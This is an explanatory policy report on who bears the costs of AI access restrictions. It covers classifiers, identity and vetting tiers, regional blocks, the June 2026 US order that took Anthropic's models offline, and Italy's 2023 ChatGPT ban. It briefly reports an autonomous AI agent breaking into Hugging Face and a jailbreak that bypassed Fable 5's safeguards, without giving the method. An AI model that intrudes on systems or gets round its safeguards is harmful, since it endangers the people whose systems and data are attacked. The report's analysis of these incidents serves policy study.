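# Who bears the costs of restricting access to frontier AI models

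## Kinds of access restriction and the groups they affect

An access restriction is any rule or technical measure that limits who may use an artificial intelligence (AI) model or what they may use it for. Developers and governments apply such restrictions mainly to frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, because the capabilities that help a programmer or a biologist can also help someone break into a network or make a pathogen. The restrictions of 2025 and 2026 range from filters that block individual questions to decisions to keep a model inside the company that built it. All of them burden someone, often people other than those the rule's makers had in mind.

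Governments define "frontier" models differently. California's 2025 law covers models whose training took more than 10²⁶ computing operations, ten times the level at which the European Union's AI Act adds requirements, as the law firm DLA Piper (2025) notes. The White House's executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, instead uses a classified test of a model's cyber capabilities. A computing threshold may miss a small, efficient model, and a cyber test does not measure capabilities in biology.

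Most people use these models through a chat product, on a website or in an app. Software developers use an application programming interface (API), which lets their own programs send requests to the model, and they pay by the amount of text. Claude Fable 5.1, a general-release model from Anthropic, costs $10 per million tokens (word fragments) sent and $50 per million received, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). In both cases the model stays on machines its developer controls, so the developer can monitor use, refuse a request or close an account.

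The third route is to download the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, and run it elsewhere. Nobody can recall an open-weight model once copies exist, but someone who can download it may still lack the hardware to run it. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) puts the cost of the chips needed to run Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model at $200,000 or more. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) notes that the developer of Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model from July 2026, recommends at least 64 specialised processors.

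### The restrictions, from mildest to most severe

The mildest restriction blocks individual requests without restricting the user's account. A separate program called a safety classifier checks requests or answers and blocks or redirects those it flags as dangerous. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic, when it released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, said it would block answers in areas such as biology and cybersecurity and have a weaker model answer most of those requests instead. A student who asks an innocent question about a virus may therefore get a worse answer from the weaker model.

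Identity checks limit access to people who can prove who they are. According to Anthropic's help page *Identity verification on Claude*, users who are asked to verify their identity must show a physical passport, driving licence or national identity card, and may have to take a live selfie. Student cards, digital IDs and temporary paper documents are not accepted. Most people lose a few minutes and some privacy, but those without a valid photo ID cannot pass the check.

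With vetted access, the developer checks users' purpose as well as their identity and gives fuller access to those who pass. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) describes three levels of access. If a user asks for a working exploit for an already public flaw in a web toolkit, to confirm that a repair holds, the default model refuses or offers harmless aids such as a version scanner. A user approved for OpenAI's security programme gets the exploit and instructions, but the model declines requests to run it against a live system. Only the third level, for specialists such as penetration testers (whom organisations pay to attack their own systems), allows that. Anthropic has a similar three-tier scheme, which is closed to users of the free plan (*Cyber Verification Program*, 2026). Vetting could also govern downloads. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) suggests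 releasing the weights of some high-risk models only to credentialed researchers, an approach based on biomedical archives such as the UK Biobank.

Regional blocks exclude people by location, whatever their purpose. Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) extended the company's blocks to firms controlled by companies from unsupported regions, wherever the firms operate. A further update took effect on 12 November 2026. That month, OpenAI instead began to screen outside services that pass on direct access to its models, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic and OpenAI Set Different Rules for AI Model Access* (2026).

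A delayed release makes nearly everyone wait. In June 2026 OpenAI limited its GPT-5.6 Sol model to about 20 customers approved by the US government and said it expected wider availability within weeks, according to the Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review* (2026). OpenAI had also delayed the largest version of GPT-2, which it published in 2019, 264 days after announcing it. One purpose of a delay is to let chosen defenders find and repair weaknesses before attackers get the same tool. This works only if the repairs are in place by then.

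A government licence requirement would go further, since a developer could not release a model without official permission. The June 2026 executive order disclaims any such requirement and sets up a voluntary scheme in which the government may examine a model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it. Governments can still intervene without a licensing law. That same month, Anthropic disabled two of its models worldwide in response to a US order to bar foreign nationals from them (Stanciuc, 2026, *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic's top models*).

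The strictest restriction is not to release the model at all. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) proposes a fixed capability ceiling above which nobody should build or deploy a system. Developers have sometimes withheld a model only temporarily. Anthropic at first gave only a handful of organisations access to its Mythos model, through a programme called Project Glasswing, and then released a public version with safeguards less than three months later, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026).

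This ranking describes the public as a whole and can be badly wrong for an individual. A regional block has the same effect on a resident of the blocked region as no release, and a classifier may block the only task for which a penetration tester wanted the model.

### Who gains and who loses

Legitimate users are people whose purposes a restriction is not meant to block. Most are ordinary users, who rarely ask for anything close to what is restricted. Security testers and biologists are also legitimate users, but their daily work resembles the misuse that classifiers are built to detect. In July 2026 an autonomous AI agent broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The company's response team had more than 17,000 recorded attacker events to analyse, and commercial models refused requests that contained real attack commands. The team completed the analysis with GLM 5.2, an open-weight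 model it ran on its own machines. Commey, who recounts the case, cautions that a refusal rate cannot be estimated from one incident.

Misusers differ mostly in how they respond when a model refuses. Opportunistic misusers do harm when it takes little effort, skill or money, and otherwise give up or switch tools. Organised criminals and states can pay for access through intermediaries, and some states can also steal a model's weights or build a rival model. The remaining groups are the developer, its competitors, and third parties who never use the model but whom an attacker could harm or a defender could protect.

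| Group | What a restriction can cost them | What it can give them |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary users | Weaker answers, identity checks, loss of service | Little as users; some safety as third parties |
| Security testers, biologists | Refusals in their core work, time spent on vetting | A lead over attackers, if they pass the vetting |
| Opportunistic misusers | Often the whole capability | Nothing |
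| Organised criminals | Money and delay | Easier targets, if defenders wait longer than they do |
| States | Access to foreign models | Time to repair their own networks |
| The developer | Sales, and the expense of checks and appeals | Less blame for misuse, more control over customers |
| Competitors | Pressure to adopt similar rules | The customers who leave |
| Third parties | Slower protection, if defenders lose a tool | Fewer attacks |

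Several groups can both gain and lose from access restrictions, and the developer deserves the most attention because it usually writes the rule. Commey argues that a company which profits from controlled access, and does not bear the loss when others can no longer do defensive work, may restrict more than would be best for society. It may also restrict too little when open release wins it a market and the harm falls on others. Companies' own accounts of who bears the costs are unlikely to be neutral. OpenAI, quoted in The New Indian Express' *OpenAI restricts limited release of new model to US only*, objected that the June review kept its best tools from users, developers, enterprises, cyber defenders and global partners. The list covers people who would use the model and includes those whom a delay might protect only if they are also customers.

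### Incidence

Economists use the word incidence for the way a tax's burden actually falls. Suppose a city charges shops $1 for every bottle of soda they sell. The shop pays the bill, but it can raise its price. In the textbook case the buyers' share of the tax is

supply elasticity ÷ (supply elasticity + demand elasticity),

where elasticity is the percentage change in quantity that follows a 1% change in price. If supply responds by 2% and demand by 0.5%, buyers bear 2 ÷ 2.5, or 80 cents of the dollar. Put a second shop just across the city boundary and demand becomes far more responsive, so the shopkeeper bears most of it. The burden settles on whoever has the fewest alternatives.

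The incidence of an access restriction, like that of a tax, is how its costs and benefits fall across groups, regardless of whom it was aimed at. In both cases, it depends on who has alternatives. Commey's central result is that withholding a model delays only those who lack another route to a similar capability. If well-funded attackers find that route sooner than small defenders do, the restriction delays the defenders longer. The comparison is limited because a tax mostly moves money from one party to another, whereas refusing a request can deprive the user of value without anyone else gaining it.

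Anthropic's November 2026 policy, for example, kept Ukraine on its list of supported places but excluded Crimea and four provinces that Russia partly or wholly occupies. Those provinces include the cities of Zaporizhzhia and Kherson, which Ukraine controls. OBOZ.UA's *Anthropic заблокувала Claude на окупованих і прифронтових територіях України* found that Claude no longer worked in Zaporizhzhia on mobile or fixed connections, though it opened through a virtual private network (VPN), which hides a user's location. According to izvestia.kiev.ua's *ШІ-сервіс Claude більше недоступний у Запоріжжі та Херсоні*, the rule also covers companies registered or headquartered in these provinces, even for staff who work elsewhere. The block therefore also affected people living outside the occupied areas, especially those without a VPN.

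The developer also bears some of the cost. Vedomosti's *Около 90% российских пользователей Claude могли столкнуться с ограничениями* (2026) calculated from Anthropic's share prospectus that customers the company later judged to be breaking its rules brought in 5–7% of its revenue from January to September 2026, or $1.66–2.33 billion. The figure covers violators everywhere and is an upper limit on the loss, since some will find a way back as paying customers.

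### Uplift, counterfactual, marginal risk and substitute

The benefit of restricting access depends partly on uplift, which is how much a model raises a person's chance of completing a harmful task above what that person could do without it. Satellite navigation provides a similar kind of uplift for a harmless task. A visitor who would find an address on time in 50 trips out of 100 without the device, and in 95 with it, gains 45 percentage points. A local taxi driver who would manage 97 without it gains almost nothing. Uplift therefore depends on the person and the task as much as on the model.

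The counterfactual is what would have happened without the model or, when the question is about a rule, without the restriction. Nobody observes it. For example, a man who takes a cold remedy and recovers in a week does not know whether it worked, because most colds pass in about a week.

Marginal risk is the risk a model adds beyond that from tools already available. It is small when those tools already make the same harm easy. A substitute is another model, tool or source of help that a person can turn to when a developer withholds a model. Withholding a model may only delay people who can easily switch to a substitute, but it may stop others from doing the task at all. A substitute also has to be good enough for the task. Commey points out that one model may replace another for finding software flaws but not for carrying out a break-in.

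### Two earlier frameworks

Kembery and Reed (2024) proposed in *AI Safety Frameworks Should Include Procedure for Model Access Decisions* that companies fill in an Access Assessment Matrix before they open or close a model. Its rows are four kinds of recipient: governments and their AI safety institutes, trusted auditors and partners, the research community, and the public. Its columns are four styles of access: chat, an API that returns the model's output, an API for fine-tuning (further training on the customer's own data), and downloadable weights. Each of the 16 cells receives one of three verdicts: strong evidence of safety and benefit, a need for more research, or signs that the harm might outweigh the benefit. A companion piece, *Position Paper* (2024), urges companies to publish the criteria behind such decisions.

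The matrix usefully separates who gets access from what kind they get. But each verdict combines the recipients' benefit with the risk to everyone else, so no cell shows who bears the burden. The matrix includes misusers in "the public" and has no row for third parties. Kembery and Reed name three harms of excessive restriction (slower safety research, valuable uses that are never developed, and a more unequal share of power over AI), but the matrix doesn't show which groups bear them.

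*Beyond Release* distinguishes a model that is available from one that people can use. Solaiman and colleagues divide access into resourcing (hardware and money), technical usability (interfaces, skills, eligibility rules) and utility (such as the languages a model handles well), and list benefits and risks for each variable. They acknowledge that the people affected change with the variable and the situation. For instance, regional limits may prevent misuse in or from a region, but may also leave its population behind in skills. High running costs deter some malicious users but also exclude some poor users. This is much closer to a study of incidence, but the paper lists the effects without combining them, so a reader cannot add up what a university biologist, for example, loses across all the variables, or compare that with what others gain.

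### An assessment in five steps

To find out which groups a restriction burdens, an assessor has to consider each group separately from the start. For example, a classifier might block 1,000 requests for exploit code each month. The numbers in this example are invented.

1. Establish whom the restriction reaches. A review of the blocked requests finds that 970 came from security staff and 30 from misusers.
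2. Measure what legitimate users lose. Each false positive, meaning a legitimate request that a safeguard blocks or downgrades, costs 20 minutes, which makes about 323 hours a month.
3. Estimate what misusers are denied. Of the 30, 24 get the same help from another model that day and 6 give up. If the model would have raised each one's chance of success by 10 percentage points, the classifier prevents 0.6 successful attacks a month (6 × 0.10).
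4. Ask how long the effect lasts. After five months an equally capable open-weight model appears, and even casual misusers can run it. The classifier has by then prevented three attacks and will prevent no more. If it stays in place for a full year, the security staff lose 3,880 hours.
5. Compare the results across groups. At $100 an hour the staff have lost $388,000, so the restriction breaks even if the average prevented attack would have done about $129,000 of damage.

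The answer depends heavily on the third and fourth steps, for which evidence is hardest to get. If 12 misusers had given up instead of 6, the break-even damage would be half as large. Even when a restriction passes the test, the burden stays with the security staff, while the people spared an attack bear none of it and will probably never know they were protected.

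## Tracing whom a restriction actually reaches

A restriction can affect people and firms that its text doesn't mention. A ban on foreigners can also cut off citizens, and an order addressed to one company can stop work at a firm that has no contract with that company. An assessor can find them by asking three questions.

1. Who is the target? The people a rule names may not be the people who worry its makers. A ban on foreign nationals, for instance, names most of the world's population in order to stop a small number of hackers.
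2. Can the provider tell the target group apart from everyone else? This is the group's separability. It depends on what the provider knows about its users, how much time it has to find out more, and what it risks by getting someone wrong.
3. Who is at the end of the chain? Many people use a model through a reseller, a cloud platform (a company that rents out computing power and software) or a tool with the model built in. The assessor follows each route to the last person who loses something, who may not know which model the tool uses.

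When separability is low, a provider may block people whom the rule permits. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a service has 1,000 users, of whom 600 are foreign, and that a new rule bars foreigners. A nationality check that is right 95% of the time admits 30 foreigners by mistake and blocks 20 citizens. The 410 people who get through pay $50 a month each, for a total of $20,500. After the provider spends $5,000 on the checks, $15,500 is left. If it expects to pay more than about $517 in penalties for each foreigner it wrongly admits (15,500 ÷ 30), it is better off shutting the service down. Then all 400 citizens lose a model that the rule allows them to use. If only two of the foreigners were dangerous, the shutdown also cuts off 998 people who were not.

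### The order of 12 June 2026

The US government's order against Anthropic is the clearest real case. On 9 June 2026, the company released two versions of one underlying model. Claude Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was available to the public. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to trusted partners in Project Glasswing, for defensive security work.

Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, then found a jailbreak that bypassed some of Fable 5's safeguards, and Amazon told Anthropic. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding on 11 June during a call with White House officials about something else. They sent him to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and Jassy told Bessent he was concerned about the cyber capabilities of all frontier models. *How Amazon and the White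 House ended Anthropic's Fable* (Axios, 2026) reports that at least five other companies called senior officials that night and the next morning.

On 12 June the government gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down. The company did not, and at 5:21 that afternoon it received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. According to Bloomberg's report, carried by Business Standard, the letter required Anthropic to get a licence before exporting either model to any country or giving it to any "foreign person", wherever that person was. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties. US export rules treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as a "deemed export", so the order also covered a French engineer in San Francisco. Anthropic noted in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the order covered its own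 foreign employees too.

By about 10 p.m. Anthropic had switched off both models for everyone. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time. Its existing identity checks would not have helped, since they accept a driving licence, which generally does not prove nationality. Mythos 5 was used by a short list of known organisations, but a list of organisations does not show the nationality of each employee who uses the model.

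This narrow rule may have been meant to affect people outside its stated target. According to a US official quoted in Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called Lutnick when he realised that the letter would force the models offline, and Lutnick replied that this was the goal. If this account is right, officials wanted the models offline, and the nationality restriction was only the legal means of achieving that. Even a perfect nationality check would not have satisfied them, because it would have kept the models online for American customers.

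### Stated and unstated reasons

Lutnick gave no reason in the letter, though he cited laws on civilian technology that an adversary's military could use for intelligence. Officials and advisers pointed to the jailbreak. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, wrote that Amodei had dismissed it as a minor risk and refused to fix it. Albergotti (2026), in *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, cited a person familiar with the matter who said the order also stemmed from officials' suspicion that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic replied that the White House had never raised this in their talks about the order.

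Officials had also lost trust in how Anthropic chose its partners. Herrera and Nolan, citing The Washington Post, write that the administration approved a list of 111 organisations for Mythos and then learned that Anthropic had added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecommunications firm that officials suspected of ties to China. The National Security Agency (NSA) was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out.

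Each reason implies a different target. Anyone, including an American criminal, could use a jailbreak to do harm, so a rule that covers only foreigners is too narrow. A rule that covers all foreigners is far too broad for preventing Chinese access to Mythos, which concerns a few organisations that Anthropic can cut off by name. A source close to the company says it did this to one telecommunications firm when the government asked. Some critics suspected a third motive, punishment for Anthropic's earlier dispute with the Pentagon over military uses of its models, but Sacks denied this.

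Anthropic objected that the jailbreak gave attackers nothing new. The company tested other models on the flaws in Amazon's report and found that less capable ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K2.7, could also identify them. Amazon's researchers had also obtained code showing how to exploit one of the flaws, and all eight other models that Anthropic tried could produce the same demonstration. More than 100 cybersecurity leaders made a similar point in an open letter. Katie Moussouris of Luta Security, who received the report from Anthropic, told Axios that the government's response seemed out of line with the report's contents.

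If they are right, the marginal risk from this jailbreak was close to zero, and withdrawing the model took almost nothing away from people who would misuse it. The government could answer that one gap in the safeguards suggests others, and that these safeguards protected a model with more dangerous skills than any competitor's. An official told Axios that no other model had reached Mythos's level. According to a US official, the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the NSA also judged Anthropic's first fixes inadequate. Anthropic says CAISI's researchers considered both the old and new safeguards extraordinarily strong. The public evidence favours Anthropic on what the jailbreak exposed, but there is much less evidence about what a more determined attacker might have found.

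### Who paid

Different groups waited different lengths of time to regain access. The government let a set of US organisations regain access to Mythos 5 on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Anthropic restored access to Fable 5 from 1 July.

| Group | Did the order name them? | Time without the model |
|---|---|---|
| Approved US organisations using Mythos 5 | Only their foreign staff | 14 days |
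| US citizens using Fable 5 directly | No | 19 days |
| Foreigners using Fable 5 directly | Yes | 19 days |
| Customers of Fable 5 through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud | Only the foreign ones | At least 19 days, with no date promised on 30 June |
| Foreign partners using Mythos 5 | Yes | No return date on 30 June |

The more dangerous model became available again first, probably because officials could review a list of just over 100 companies and agencies but couldn't review every member of the public.

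Among the US customers, firms that had built Fable 5 into their own products had the most work to do. According to a legal analysis on Mondaq, sales platforms, coding tools and automated agents might all call the model, and some of these tools automatically adopt the newest version. So a firm could depend on Fable 5 without having chosen it. The firm had to find each connection, check that its contracts, data rules and testing requirements allowed a change, and then redirect the connection, perhaps to Claude Opus 4.8, which stayed available.

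Such chains can be long. Under a partnership with Anthropic, the Indian company Tata Consultancy Services is to supply Claude to 50,000 of its employees in 56 countries and build products on it for clients in finance, healthcare and the public sector. If one of those products had called Fable 5, a clerk at a client's office could have lost a feature because of a letter sent to a company in San Francisco. In June most chains were still short. The blog post *Quantitative Analysis* cites the research firm Forrester's judgment that direct losses were limited because the model had been out for only about 72 hours and few businesses had integrated it deeply.

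The order named foreign staff at US companies most plainly, but the blanket shutdown partly hid the burden on them by cutting off everyone. If Anthropic had been able to check nationality, only the foreign staff would have lost the models while their American colleagues kept them, and their employers would have had to run two sets of tools for one team.

Some subscribers had upgraded their plan just to use Fable 5. According to user reports and press coverage collected by Tech Jack Solutions, those who upgraded between 9 and 14 June could get a partial refund if they cancelled by 20 June. This evidence is weak, and the reported refund conflicts with Anthropic's standard terms, under which payments are generally non-refundable. If the deadline was real, subscribers had to decide whether to cancel without knowing whether the model would return, which it did 11 days after the deadline.

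Anthropic itself sent engineers to Washington and trained a new safety classifier, which flags more harmless coding requests than the old one. It also promised the government earlier access to future models, along with staff and computing power for tests. In its share prospectus, the company warns that similar orders could follow and could damage its reputation even if the government later lifted them, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026).

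The financial loss is hard to isolate. FutureSearch, which forecasts company finances, estimated what Anthropic would be worth 90 days ahead. The low end of its likely range was about $627 billion during the ban and about $720 billion after it, while its central estimate stayed near $1.1 trillion. These forecasts do not measure a loss. Anthropic's revenue for July to September was $16.8 billion, up 45% from the previous quarter. That growth was slow for Anthropic, but the blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, attributes the slowdown to stronger competition, unpopular models and rules on keeping customers' data, and also mentions claims of a seasonal dip.

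### What usage data show about switching

If customers moved to other models, the companies that make those models gained from the order. *Quantitative Analysis* looked for such gains in data from OpenRouter, a service through which software developers send requests to hundreds of models from different companies. The table gives some companies' shares of the text developers sent through OpenRouter in June, measured in tokens.

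| Company | 2–8 June | 9–15 June | 16–22 June | 23–29 June |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 19.1% | 20.7% | 17.7% | 17.6% |
| Z.ai (GLM models) | 0% | 0% | 4.7% | 6.7% |
| DeepSeek | 28.9% | 24.5% | 25.3% | 22.1% |
| MiniMax | 12.0% | 15.6% | 11.6% | 11.3% |
| OpenAI | 3.4% | 2.9% | 4.3% | 4.5% |

Anthropic lost 3.1 percentage points after the week of the launch, while Z.ai, a Chinese developer of open-weight models, gained 6.7. The post concludes that Z.ai took most of what Anthropic lost. The data cannot establish this, mainly because Z.ai released a new model, GLM-5.2, on 16 and 17 June, at about a tenth of Fable 5's price. That model would have attracted developers even if Fable 5 had stayed online. No export order had affected MiniMax, another Chinese company, yet it lost 4.3 points over the same two weeks, more than Anthropic did.

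The starting points are also doubtful. Interest in Fable 5 had raised Anthropic's share in the week of the launch, and compared with the week before the launch, its share was down by only 1.5 points. Z.ai started with nearly 2% of the traffic, not zero. The post's daily figures show an older GLM model handling about 63 billion tokens a day in early June, or 441 billion a week out of roughly 24 trillion.

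Token counts can also mislead, because some models use more tokens than others for the same job. The post gives about 42,000 tokens for GLM-5.2 and 16,000 for GPT-5.5. Company totals also leave out switches from Fable 5 to another Anthropic model, which were probably the easiest to make. Developers who use a service like OpenRouter can change models with little effort, so they probably switch more readily than a hospital or a bank.

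The figures suggest that some developers adopted a Chinese open-weight model within days of its release, but it is unknown how many did so because of the order. A convincing test would track customers who had used Fable 5 before 12 June and compare them with similar customers who had not.

### The limited release of GPT-5.6 Sol

At the government's request, OpenAI began a limited preview of its GPT-5.6 series on 26 June and told the government who was taking part. It did not publicly name the roughly 20 approved customers, according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026). The administration cleared a broad launch 12 days later, on 8 July.

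The provider could separate permitted users from everyone else here because the restriction named who could use the model. A provider can always recognise 20 customers on a list, whereas a ban on foreigners requires it to classify every user. Everyone not on the list has to wait, whatever their nationality or purpose. But no one lost a tool they already relied on, so no product stopped working and no subscriber needed a refund. Delaying a model usually harms its future users less than withdrawing it for the same number of days would harm existing users.

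Even so, the limit affected people who had no interest in the new capabilities. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) lists three models in the restricted preview, including Sol, the most powerful, and Terra, which performed about as well as the existing GPT-5.5 at half the price. A small business that only wanted to cut its bill had to wait for a security review prompted by much more capable systems. An assessor who looked only at Sol would miss that business.

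### De facto licensing

A licensing system is de facto when no general law requires official permission but developers still wait for it, because they have seen what can happen to those who do not. Adam Conner, who works on technology policy at the Center for American Progress, a think tank, argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published in August, that the United States now has one. He concedes that no single step created the system, but argues that the June order showed the penalty for resisting, OpenAI then held back its model on request, and the government's later approval completed the pattern. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) had reached a similar conclusion by 26 June.

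By contrast, the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* describes the provisions of the 2 June executive order as voluntary oversight that stops short of formal licensing. That is accurate about the text, but in practice the two June releases support Conner, as does an administration official's statement to Axios that any model at Mythos' level or above would need to go through the government. Two releases are limited evidence, however, and OpenAI might have agreed to a short delay anyway.

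By October the government had still not published the framework the executive order called for. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, an analysis for the legal publication Lawfare, asks which models the framework covers, who has access to it, and whether it prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments. Without those answers, outsiders cannot identify the target group, so they cannot trace who bears the cost. Secrecy also makes favouritism hard to detect. Conner's August article describes a hypothetical case in which officials name one party's national committee a trusted partner before an election and refuse the other party's, without outsiders knowing.

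### The case for acting quickly

A government may still need to restrict a model within hours, because someone who finds a serious jailbreak can use it at once and Congress cannot pass a law that fast. Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* recounts that one official told Politico export controls were a last resort after hours of begging Anthropic to cooperate. Another source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the order would never have happened if Anthropic had moved to fix the flaw or pause access.

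Many of the order's critics accept the need for such a power. The dispute is mostly about what officials should have to show, and to whom. Anthropic supports a legal process for the government to block unsafe releases. Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, told MeriTalk that the government must be able to stop a release in extraordinary situations, but under clear rules that prevent impulsive decisions and political favouritism. Conner's August article also accepts a temporary power to restrict models, subject to disclosure and court review.

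The Atlantic Council's article proposes that officials produce a written finding of broad, ongoing harm before they suspend a widely used model, and send it to the relevant congressional committees within 48 hours. The suspension would expire after 30 days unless officials renewed it with new evidence. The time limit would have changed nothing in June, because the controls lasted only 18 days. Requiring a written finding probably would have made a difference, because Anthropic knew of no jailbreak that had led to harm. But requiring ongoing harm would also stop officials from acting on strong evidence of an attack that had not yet begun, when speed matters most. A standard of serious and imminent harm would avoid this problem but cause more false alarms.

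A fast order can also be narrower if it targets something the provider can observe. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality in an afternoon, but its classifiers already sorted requests by subject, if imperfectly. The government could have asked it to block everything related to cybersecurity on Fable 5 until a fix was ready. This would mostly have affected security staff, while people using the model for translation or tax advice would have kept access. Officials might have doubted that the block would work, since the jailbreak had bypassed the same kind of safeguard. That would have been a reason to test the block and order a full shutdown only if it failed.

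## Measuring what legitimate users lose

A penetration tester may lose access to a model, a biologist may get a weaker one, and a firm may avoid using one for fear of another shutdown. An assessor should measure these losses separately before adding them up, because each needs its own method and no method captures everything.

| Loss | How to measure it | What the measure misses |
|---|---|---|
| No access | Compare people who lost the model with similar people who kept it | People who get round the block; harm that builds up later |
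| Delay | Count the days and multiply by the value of a day's use | The advantage that goes to whoever had the model first |
| Refused requests | Count refusals in the developer's logs, or send the model requests known to be harmless | Time spent rewording; requests that people no longer bother to send |
| A weaker model's answer | Run the same tasks with and without the safeguards | Extra checking by users who suspect a downgrade |
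| Uncertainty | Survey customers, and look at what they spend on backup tools | People who never signed up |

A survey can cover all five losses at once, but people remember one infuriating refusal better than forty rewordings that took a minute each, and a survey of customers misses those who quit. Willingness to pay expresses the losses in dollars. An economist asks how much a user would pay to keep the model for another month, or accept to go without it. The answers depend on income as well as need. If a bank would pay $500 and a student can spare only $10, adding up the dollars counts the bank's loss as fifty times the student's, even if both lose the same ten hours. The method also leaves out third parties. A hospital's security officer may value the model at $200 a month without counting the harm a break-in would do to patients.

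### Italy's ChatGPT ban

On 1 April 2023, Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT on privacy grounds, and Italians regained access late that month. This created a natural experiment, an event outside researchers' control that restricts some people but not others like them. Because the ban was sudden and applied only in Italy, two economists, David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky, could compare Italian programmers with programmers in nearby countries.

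The study used public records from GitHub, a site where programmers store and collaborate on code. It estimated the ban's effect using difference-in-differences, which subtracts the change in output among programmers elsewhere from the change among Italians over the same days. If Italian output fell by 3% in a week when output elsewhere fell by 2%, the estimated effect of the ban would be a fall of 1 percentage point.

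Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, followed 8,193 GitHub users in Italy, Austria and France and reported that Italian output fell by around 50% in the first two working days after Italy's ChatGPT ban. That figure comes from one measure, the chance that a user published a release (a packaged version of a program, ready for others to install) on a given day. Among users who listed an employer or other organisation, the chance fell by 1.2 percentage points from an average of 2.4%, and the effect was gone after two days. Users without a listed organisation showed no clear change, and neither did three broader measures of activity.

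The sample contained only about 960 Italians with a listed organisation. Over two days, a drop of 1.2 percentage points among them amounts to roughly 23 fewer cases of someone publishing a release. Because the numbers are so small, the margin of error is wide, from a fall of about a tenth to one of about nine-tenths.

*The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024), the later version, covers more than 36,000 users, adds Spain, and compares the four working days before the ban with the four after it. It also divides users by experience, counting those who opened a GitHub account before 2017 as experienced. The table gives the estimated effect of the ban in percentage points, with the average level in brackets.

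| Users | Any output on a given day | Closing an issue (a reported bug or task) | Share of proposed code changes accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | +0.6 (23.1%) | −0.5 (1.4%) | +0.5 (3.6%) |
| Less experienced | +1.9 (23.4%) | −0.2 (0.9%) | +1.2 (2.6%) |
| Experienced | −0.8 (22.9%) | −0.8 (2.0%) | −0.3 (4.7%) |

Less experienced programmers seem to have done slightly more and better work without ChatGPT, while experienced ones closed fewer issues. After a correction for the chance effects that come from testing many outcomes, only the rise in accepted changes among less experienced users remains clearly significant. In a comparison of people working on the same project, experienced Italians' output fell by about a fifth on one of three measures.

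They suggest that ChatGPT's errors had been holding beginners back. They cite a test in which it answered 52% of 517 programming questions incorrectly, and beginners are less able to spot such mistakes. They also acknowledge that the chatbot may simply have distracted beginners. Account age is a rough measure of experience, since a veteran programmer may have joined GitHub only recently.

The two versions differ mainly because the first measures a rare event over two days among users with a listed organisation, while the second measures everyday activity over four days among all users. The explanation has also changed since 2023, when the economists thought Italians had lost time looking for ways round the ban. The 2024 paper replaces the earlier one, so it would be wrong to quote the 50% figure as Italy's loss of productivity. Both versions find that losses, where they appear, fall mostly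 on people with older accounts.

Both versions show that people looked for workarounds almost at once. On the first working day of the ban, Google's index of Italian searches about VPNs was 52 points higher, on a 100-point scale, than the pattern in other EU countries would predict. Actual use also rose, with about 9% more Italians that week connecting to Tor, a network that hides a user's location, through unlisted "bridges" that are harder to block. Many employers forbid such tools on work machines, so the workarounds probably helped people at home more than in the office.

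Italy's ChatGPT ban is a poor guide to the size of losses in 2026. ChatGPT was about four months old when the ban began, and GitHub Copilot, Claude and Google's Bard remained available. Current models also do work that their users cannot. According to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, the investment firm Millennium found that Fable 5.1 could identify the cause of a rare crash that the firm's engineers had failed to explain for several years. A beginner who loses a model like that is unlikely to become more productive. The Italian results are more useful for understanding behaviour. They show that people start looking for a way around a ban within a day, and that an average effect near zero can combine a gain for one group with a loss for another.

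### Identical requests from different people

Most restrictions leave the model available and filter what people ask it. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (Wybitul, 2025) explains why a filter that checks only the request cannot avoid harming someone. One example is a question about which features of a virus's surface proteins human antibodies recognise. A vaccine designer needs the answer, and so does someone who has split a plan to evade immunity into innocent-looking pieces.

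Suppose 99 vaccine designers and one misuser send exactly that question. The filter receives the same text 100 times, so it must either block the designers along with the misuser or let them all through. Better training cannot solve this, because nothing in the text distinguishes the misuser from the designers.

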